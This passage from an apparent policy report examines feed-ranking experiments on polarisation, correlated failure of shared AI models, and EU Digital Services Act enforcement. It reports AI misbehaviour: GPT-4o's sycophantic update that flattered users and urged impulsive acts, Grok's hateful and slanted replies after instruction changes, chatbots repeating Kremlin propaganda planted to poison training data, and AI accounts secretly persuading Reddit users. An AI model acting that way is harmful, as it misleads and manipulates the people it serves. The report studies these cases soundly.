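Facebook later reversed some of its choices. In spring 2020 it stopped favouring posts about civic issues and health for being likely to spread through chains of reshares, after tests showed that the change reduced false content. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it significantly reduced interactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had also, since 2017, given each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five points, compared with one for a like. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

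### Switching the ranking off

In an early experiment, published in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, a figure given in *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on research methods. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. The first group's own posts then became very slightly less positive, and the second group's very slightly less negative. The experiment is now remembered mainly because nobody had asked the users to take part. Its result matters here because the posts these users wrote then appeared in other people's feeds.

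Before the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of larger studies. In one of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

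They also found no effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people who support the opposing party. Other teams removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources, and they found no effect on polarisation either. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the first four papers and wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

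### What ranking promotes, and what hostile posts do

A feed can promote hostile content even if switching it off does not make users less hostile. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested which tweets Twitter's ranking selected. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of their tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

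Tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users said they liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

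Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted would not have solved the problem. When Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed, it was less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the feed would have a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes.

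Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether changing people's exposure to partisan hostility affects how they feel about the other party. The week-long experiment involved 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. The researchers used a browser extension to rearrange the users' feeds as they loaded, without the platform's help. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as polarising.

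In one experiment, the extension moved these posts down, which reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other experiment, the extension added such posts, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79).

Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so few could have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. There was no detectable change in reshares, likes or time on the site. But the participants were all partisans who saw a lot of political content on X, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended.

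### Switching the ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the null results of 2020. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could compare the effects of switching ranking on and off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, relative to people who kept their old feed.

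| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second was. X's ranking showed people more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Switching it off does not undo those follows, so the activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds.

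However, the two columns cover different groups of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and although Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, they could not rule out differences in personality. Neither switch affected polarisation or party loyalty. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and another owner might choose a ranking that favours the other side or neither.

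### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, run around the 2024 US election. It included 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X and lasted up to six months. A control group kept the normal ranking, while a browser extension gave the others one of five alternatives, which favoured constructive posts, content that both parties might value, or reliable news.

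Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The combined index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. Trust in other people rose slightly, but there was no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

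The effect is small, and many participants left before the final survey. It is still notable because the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, since politicians and other writers would then have a reason to post differently, but their experiment could not test this.

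### What changing one feed leaves out

Suppose a new ranking rule changes a person's hostility by $a$ when it applies to her own feed, and by a further $s$ when it applies to everyone else's. An experiment on a few thousand users measures only $a$, because the people it compares have the same surroundings. Introducing the rule for everyone would change her hostility by $a + s$.

A change to a social media feed can have a much larger effect through users' friends than it has on users directly. In a Facebook experiment with 61 million people, some users saw a message that let them share that they had voted and showed how many others had voted. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Counting only the direct effect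 would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

Feed experiments miss some of a feed's effect because participants' friends keep their old feeds. A person given a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found in their ranked feeds and reshared. The experiments may miss more of the effect because people who write for an audience don't change what they post. A Polish party has no reason to soften its posts when only a few thousand people get a new feed, even if those people are Polish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter, which its authors attributed partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received.

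Another problem is that participants had already used ranked feeds for years. The effects of that use may persist after ranking is removed, so three months without ranking cannot show what years of it did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most of these problems make effects look smaller than they are.

Experiments can also make effects look too large. Experiments found that fact-checking notes reduce the sharing of false posts, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 election predicted that they would hardly change how many people saw falsehoods, because posts often spread widely before a note appears. Competition for attention has a similar effect. If a platform promotes 10 writers out of 100, they may draw many readers away from the other 90, but nobody gains if it promotes all 100 equally. And if every feed demoted hostile posts, some writers might learn to express hostility in ways the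 software misses, so $s$ would cancel part of $a$.

### Changing whole communities

One solution is to randomise groups of connected people, so that friends get the same feed and influence each other as they would if everyone's feed changed. Companies already do this. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that randomising a feed's viewers cannot measure its effect on the people who write posts. It describes a method LinkedIn introduced in 2019 that randomises clusters of connected users instead. Huq and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by giving everyone in a session the same kind of AI help.

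The drawback is a loss of precision, because people in the same group resemble one another. With groups of $m$ people and a correlation of $\rho$ between members' outcomes, a sample of $n$ people is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In groups of 200 with a correlation of just 0.02, 4,000 people count as about 800.

Before Mexico's 2018 elections, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues randomly varied the share of voters in each municipality targeted with Facebook advertisements about local misspending. The advertisements helped incumbent parties with clean records, and their effect per precinct was larger in municipalities where they targeted 80% of voters than where they targeted 20%. The difference also appeared in precincts that received no advertisements. This is good evidence that effects can grow when a whole community sees the same thing, although the experiment tested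 advertising rather than feed ranking.

Staggered launches can provide a comparison without an experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, who contributed a chapter to CEPR's *The Political Economy of Social Media*, compared colleges that already had Facebook with colleges that didn't yet. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But Facebook had no news feed for most of that period, so the finding is about the network itself rather than the ranking of posts.

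A trial in the English city of Bradford will test what happens when whole school year groups reduce their social media use together. The six-week trial is due to include 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, with a full launch planned for autumn 2026, according to Yorkshire & Humber ARC's *World-first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*. An app will limit daily use and impose a night-time curfew, according to Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*. Pupils should feel less left out than they would if they cut down alone. The trial measures anxiety, sleep and bullying, so it will provide little evidence about public debate.

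No comparable trial has yet changed the ranking of political posts for whole towns or countries. Such a trial may be easier on platforms that let outsiders build their own feeds. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that participants on these platforms keep their real social networks, so researchers can study how effects spread.

### What sceptics can conclude from null results

The 2020 studies are good evidence that giving one person a chronological feed for three months does not make them noticeably less partisan. This counts against the popular idea that a feed quickly turns individual users into extremists, and it fits Simon and Altay's argument that people are hard to persuade. It also means that a right to switch ranking off is unlikely to reduce polarisation much by itself, though it may be welcome for other reasons.

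Ranking may still have affected society. American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year. If feeds caused all of that rise, and leaving them reversed it at the same speed, three months away from them would reduce polarisation by 0.15 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiments to detect a change of 2 degrees, with about 600 people in each. Detecting a change of 0.15 degrees in the same way would take $(2/0.15)^2 \approx 178$ times as many people, or more than 100,000.

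A null result for polarisation also does not rule out other political effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions on current events changed while polarisation did not.

The experiments also limit what critics of social media can claim. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment moved by more than 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale in a week. If such shifts added up, they would exceed the whole scale within a year, so most of the effect must fade or level off. The possibility that an experiment missed a large effect is also not evidence that the effect exists.

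In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham argues that the results of the 2020 experiments are consistent with social media having caused all the growth in American polarisation, but he thinks it probably caused less than half. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media arrived, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Social media can't have polarised those people directly, though they may have listened to politicians and broadcasters who had learned from it what gets attention.

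## What happens when a fault or manipulation reaches every installation at once?

AI installations that share a model, data, instructions or design can go wrong together, a danger called correlated failure. A fault can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day, and its cause may be one line of text. Polarisation, by contrast, builds up over decades, which is one reason researchers find it hard to say how much of it social media caused.

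Suppose a thousand installations each run a separate system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. About ten will have a fault each year, and years with more than 20 faults will come less than once in 500 years. If all thousand run the same system, each year there is a 1% chance that all of them have the fault and a 99% chance that none does. The average is ten faults a year either way, but the worst year with the shared system has a hundred times that many.

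The shared system has no faults in 99 years out of 100, while the separate systems have a few almost every year, so a regulator who judged by last year's record would probably prefer the shared one. But the worst case matters more than the average when people cope with a fault by turning to something else. If ten of a thousand summarising tools leave out one side of a dispute, people who use the other 990 can point out the omission, but there may be nobody to do so if all thousand leave it out.

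### How far models share their errors

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this problem, which they called algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it but still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would.

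Suppose three newsrooms independently check a false rumour, and each has a 10% chance of failing to catch it. The chance that all three miss it is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If they all switch to the same AI checker, which misses 5% of false rumours, each newsroom halves its error rate, but the chance that all three miss the rumour rises fiftyfold, to 5%.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the argument in 2022 to foundation models, the large models that developers build other products on. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they argued that a bias in a shared model passes into every application built on it.

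*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same model. When copies answered the same 50 forecasting questions, the correlation averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. $N$ copies with an error correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent forecasters, so ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. In a simulated market where ten copies traded on their predictions, accuracy was 67.6%, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone.

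Agreement between different companies' models is harder to interpret. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions because both are usually right. Shared mistakes are therefore better evidence than shared answers that the models' errors are linked. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one chooses.

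### An update that flattered everybody

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, though many of them may not have used it in the few days the update was live.

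OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

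The company had four kinds of check, and none stopped the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for malicious use and high-risk subjects | No test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

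OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts. But the trial was badly suited to finding this fault, because it relied partly on user ratings to judge the new model, and those ratings had probably helped to cause the flattery. Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate sycophantic advice more highly even as it makes them less willing to apologise, so a larger trial of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

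By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

This happened quickly partly because the change was sudden, so users could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used a few days earlier. Users can't make that comparison when a tendency has been in a model from the start. This is true of the milder flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured in 11 models, which a company also can't remove by restoring the previous version.

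### Wrong answers about the news

Some faults affect several companies' products at once. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem.

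| | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's trouble with sources looks like a fault in one product, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems, in 18% to 22% of their answers. Similar rates don't prove that they made the same mistakes. If each assistant went wrong independently on a fifth of the questions, all four would fail together on only about one question in 600.

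But problems clustered on particular questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 47% of those about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Checking one assistant's answer against another's therefore gives people the least protection on complicated and fast-moving stories, where they need it most. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

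Assistants are commonly designed to answer almost every question, which may have made this worse because they will sometimes answer before the facts are known. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they gained web search.

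The study probably overstates how often ordinary users met such problems. The questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few people give, and the judges worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The assistants have also changed since. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the two rounds used slightly different methods.

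No company could undo these errors with a single rollback, because there was no recent version without them. Publishing a correction doesn't reliably help either. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after the charity had written about them.

### Instructions that an owner controls

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on X, so a change to its instructions can quickly reach a large audience. In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, reversed it and began publishing the instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler in replies after another update, which xAI said had been live for 16 hours.

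If xAI's explanation of the May incident is right, somebody with access altered Grok's replies across the whole platform without the company's managers having chosen the change. Both incidents ended quickly because the replies were so strange or hateful that users noticed them at once.

"Explain this post" is a feature that uses Grok to give readers background on other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that it had a lean nobody would have noticed. They tested a copy of the feature, built from its published instructions, on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account. They ran each post five times, and each time Grok returned three one-sentence points about it. Another company's model then classified each of the 1,170 points as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

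When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's points supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the difference in support as

$$\beta_{\text{sup}} = P(\text{pro-life point} \mid \text{pro-life post}) - P(\text{pro-choice point} \mid \text{pro-choice post}).$$

An even-handed feature would score 0. Grok's score was 0.24 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.38). A similar measure of how often Grok contradicted the two sides was 0.04 (95% credible interval 0.01 to 0.08), so the lean came mostly from agreeing with pro-life posts rather than contradicting pro-choice ones.

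The researchers removed each of the instructions' four guidelines in turn and reran the test to see whether one was responsible. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for bold and indifferent to what others think. Adding it to the other three raised the support score by 0.20 (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.28). Without it, neither lean was statistically significant.

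This is strong evidence about the cause, because only the instructions changed, not the model or the posts. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have expected this effect, and it may shift explanations of other subjects in ways nobody has measured. The audit covered only one topic, tested a copy of the feature rather than X's live version, and didn't examine whether readers changed their minds. Still, X could apparently remove the lean by deleting one sentence, and outsiders could find that sentence only because xAI had published it.

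The sexualised images on X came from a missing safeguard. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample of Grok's images, so it is an estimate rather than a minimum. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

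The images were public, so victims and journalists soon found them. In January 2026 X first limited the tool to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The users who asked for the images were responsible too, but a single decision about safeguards had let all of them make such images. Unlike ChatGPT's flattery, the images continued to do damage after the fix, because people could still keep and share them.

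### Outsiders who supply the sources

People outside an AI company can't edit the instructions it gives its chatbot, but they can publish text that ends up in the model's training data or that the chatbot finds when it searches the web. If several companies' systems draw on the same text, one manipulation campaign might affect them all.

The best-known attempt is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Its apparent purpose was to get large numbers of articles into AI training data rather than attract readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time.

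In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims and reached a much less alarming conclusion. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues think such references can result from "data voids", subjects with so little credible information that a propaganda site may be one of the few sources a chatbot can find.

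The two results may differ partly because of the questions asked. *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of an event at the American think tank FDD, describes tests in which chatbots cited more Russian propaganda as the questions became more biased. People who already half believe the propaganda would then be the most exposed to it, which fits Simon and Altay's argument that demand limits the influence of false stories.

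A newer test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), compared six chatbots with four search engines. NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories in about three quarters of their answers. They failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages (15%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

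The comparison favored the search engines, because a results page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links. Google's were mostly right, but Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. These summaries probably matter more than the chatbots, because people see them without choosing to ask an AI.

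The same dependence on shared sources can also spread corrections, since one good article could in principle improve the answers of every chatbot that finds it. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of other false stories. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not explain the whole difference.

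A government may have more influence through media it controls openly than through a hidden network. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. NPR's own test was in English, so it is weak evidence about users in those countries.

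One operator can run hundreds of AI accounts on the same model, so that a single view seems to have hundreds of supporters. A reader who counts the accounts as separate people makes the same mistake as someone who treats the forecasts of ten copies of a model as ten independent forecasts.

There is some evidence that such accounts can persuade people. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, in an experiment that the forum's moderators made public in April 2025. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that these comments changed people's stated views several times as often as human comments did. But people on that forum ask for counterarguments, and the accounts did not pretend to be a crowd that agreed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people won't recognise AI accounts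 than that groups of them have shifted a country's opinions.

### Which of these harms were collective?

The sexualised images are a clear case of aggregate harm, with thousands of identifiable victims. To show that the images also caused collective harm, researchers would have to study women and girls who did not appear in them.

The ChatGPT update probably caused aggregate harm too. OpenAI published no count of people harmed, but even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people to give bad advice about anger or impulsive decisions. Collective harm is unlikely, because five days seem too short for a society to come to expect fewer apologies or more flattery. Grok's output in 2025 exposed many people to hateful claims, but because the failure was public, it may have made readers usefully more cautious about Grok.

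Errors in AI summaries of news have the clearest route to collective harm. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. A broadcaster that reported a story correctly could therefore lose credibility, and that loss could extend to the reporting it produces for people who never use AI. A common shock in banking similarly hits sound banks as well as weak ones.

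But people's predictions about their own trust are weak evidence. In EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the organisation's deputy director general says that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", but the study did not test this. Trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, its lowest level since 2015, according to the Reuters Institute figures in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Only 10% of people in the same survey used chatbots for news, so other causes probably account for most of the fall.

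Unlike the images, the lean in "Explain this post" may have harmed no identifiable person. Any damage would be to a debate in which one side's posts regularly come with more support. That would be a collective harm, but the audit establishes only that the lean exists. For Pravda, even the size of the lean is disputed. None of these incidents is therefore a proven case of collective harm.

### Staged releases, quick reversal and different models

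The simplest safeguard is to release a change to a few people first. A small trial finds common faults but misses rare ones. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including one such user, while a release to 500 million would harm 50,000. A company would need to see no such harm among about 30,000 trial users to be 95% confident that the fault harms fewer than one user in 10,000.

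Changing the size of the trial would not have prevented the ChatGPT incident, because the problem was what the company measured. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, offer some updates to volunteers first, and take testers' vague doubts more seriously. These changes directly address the known fault but protect less against unexpected ones. Taking testers' doubts more seriously may be the most useful change, because the right test for the next fault may not exist.

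Trials of scattered individuals also miss most collective harm, for the same reason feed experiments do. A company could instead release a writing tool to whole workplaces or towns first and survey people who don't use it. But that would take months, and a company that expects a rival to release a similar tool next week has little reason to wait.

Quick reversal limits the damage from a fault once someone has noticed it. OpenAI's change of instructions took effect faster than restoring the old model, which suggests that companies should keep both options ready. But a careless or unauthorised change to the instructions can also reach every conversation within an hour through the same channel, as a change to Grok's instructions did in May 2025. Requiring a second person to approve each change, and publishing the instructions, would reduce that risk with little effort.

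Falsehoods a model learned in training are harder to reverse. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false information, such as the wrong capital for a country, and then tried to correct one of the models with accurate text. The corrected model gave the right capital when asked directly, but did little better than chance in a guessing game that depended on this fact. In another case, models stopped giving an inflated number of arson arrests during Australian bushfires but kept telling the misleading story about arson. A company that checked only the original question would think it had fixed the problem.

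Developers can try to keep such material out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This protects against known sources, but a new site can't be listed until someone notices it, and somebody has to decide which sources count as propaganda.

Using different models would have contained the ChatGPT update, which did not affect Gemini or Claude. It would also limit the reach of an owner who changed a chatbot's instructions for political reasons. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so using a variety of models need not make answers worse. However, a larger number of small companies could produce more faults in total if each had a safety team of two or three people.

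Variety helps much less when different companies' models go wrong together. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data from the internet may be why models from five families showed such similar biases. In the formula for independent forecasters, ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to about 3.3, which is already close to the limit of $1/0.3$ for any number of models. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make ten models equivalent to 5.3 independent ones. A regulator who wants protection from correlated failure should therefore focus more on whether companies use different data and training methods than on how many companies there are.

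## Can the Digital Services Act catch these harms?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to look for systemic risks in their own services and reduce them. A company can break the law by doing this badly, even if nobody can name a victim. This removes one obstacle Smuha described, that courts mostly wait for an injured person to complain. A law that required proof of collective harm would not have reached any of the incidents of 2025 and 2026. But even under the Act, a harm as diffuse as a small shift in opinion could be missed at several stages, from counting a platform's users to imposing a fine.

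### One writing tool, from designation to fine

Suppose a social network adds a button that polishes users' posts, like the one LinkedIn withdrew. An edit typically moves a post's support for a new tax by about 10 points in a random direction on a 100-point scale, but the tool also adds 2 points of support to every post. Nobody at the company planned this or knows about it.

The strictest duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 33, it designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law firm Slaughter and May counted 28 such services after the latest designations in August 2026. A tool built into a large social network meets this condition, but the same tool elsewhere might not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for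 OpenAI and the EU* that Snapchat's designation rests on its social network, not its messaging service. A tool that rewrites private messages would therefore probably escape the strictest duties. Hacker and colleagues add that the Act does not regulate AI models as such, only the services that build them in. One model could reach up to 200 million people through ten writing apps with 20 million users each, all well below the threshold.

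A designated service must assess its systemic risks under Article 34, once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The Act lists four categories of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
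- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The shift in opinion belongs under civic discourse. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal text, give little guidance on this category. Hacker and colleagues attribute the gap to disagreement among EU governments about how much responsibility platforms have for political speech.

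The tool could easily drop out at this step because nobody looks for the shift. Checks for illegal or false content would find nothing wrong, since every edited post is lawful and its writer approved it. The company would have to compare drafts with edited versions on a particular topic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point shift with the usual 5% significance test, it would need about

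$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 10}{2}\right)^2 = 196$$

pairs, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that test and that chance of success. This is a trivial amount of data for a large platform. But the company would have to think of the test and choose the right topic, and the Act does not prescribe either.

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the company has found. The company might argue that 2 points justify no more than a notice telling users to check the AI's version. The notice would cost little and look responsible, but the warnings that Röttger and colleagues tested had no reliable effect on writers' behaviour. Their more effective correction, reranking, made writers less likely to prefer the AI's text, so the company has a commercial reason to choose the notice. A regulator would at least have a clear standard,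 because the writer's own draft shows which opinion the edited post should express. For a feed or a chatbot's answer, somebody has to decide what a balanced selection looks like.

Article 37 also requires the company to pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation. The auditor can criticise a weak risk assessment, but an auditor who works from the company's own list of risks may never test a feature that the list doesn't cover.

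Outside researchers might find the shift instead. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by the authorities can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Public data would be of little use for studying the polishing button, because it includes the finished posts but not the drafts. A vetted researcher could request the drafts, though the company could object that they are confidential. Even with the drafts, a researcher could measure only the one-off bias. To find out whether the bias grows as people influence one another, someone would have to switch the tool off for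 whole communities, and Article 40 gives researchers no power to run experiments.

Finally, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It would have to prove only that the company had failed to assess the risk properly or to reduce it, not that anyone's opinion had changed. But investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). LinkedIn's tool existed for a little over two years, so a case that began a few months after its launch might have ended around the time LinkedIn withdrew it. A fine could still punish the earlier neglect and warn other companies, but it would not protect the people who had already read the posts.

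### Fines, findings and denials

The Commission's announcements differ in legal weight. A decision that a company has broken the Act is binding and can carry a fine. A preliminary finding is closer to a charge, since the company can read the Commission's evidence and reply before any decision. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding commitments, as it did over TikTok's advertising transparency in December 2025, according to Slaughter and May.

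| Company | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Verification badges and other transparency failures | Decision, December 2025, with a €120 million fine |
| Temu | Assessing the risk of illegal products | Decision, May 2026, with a €200 million fine |
| AliExpress | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | Decision, July 2026, with a €550 million fine |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
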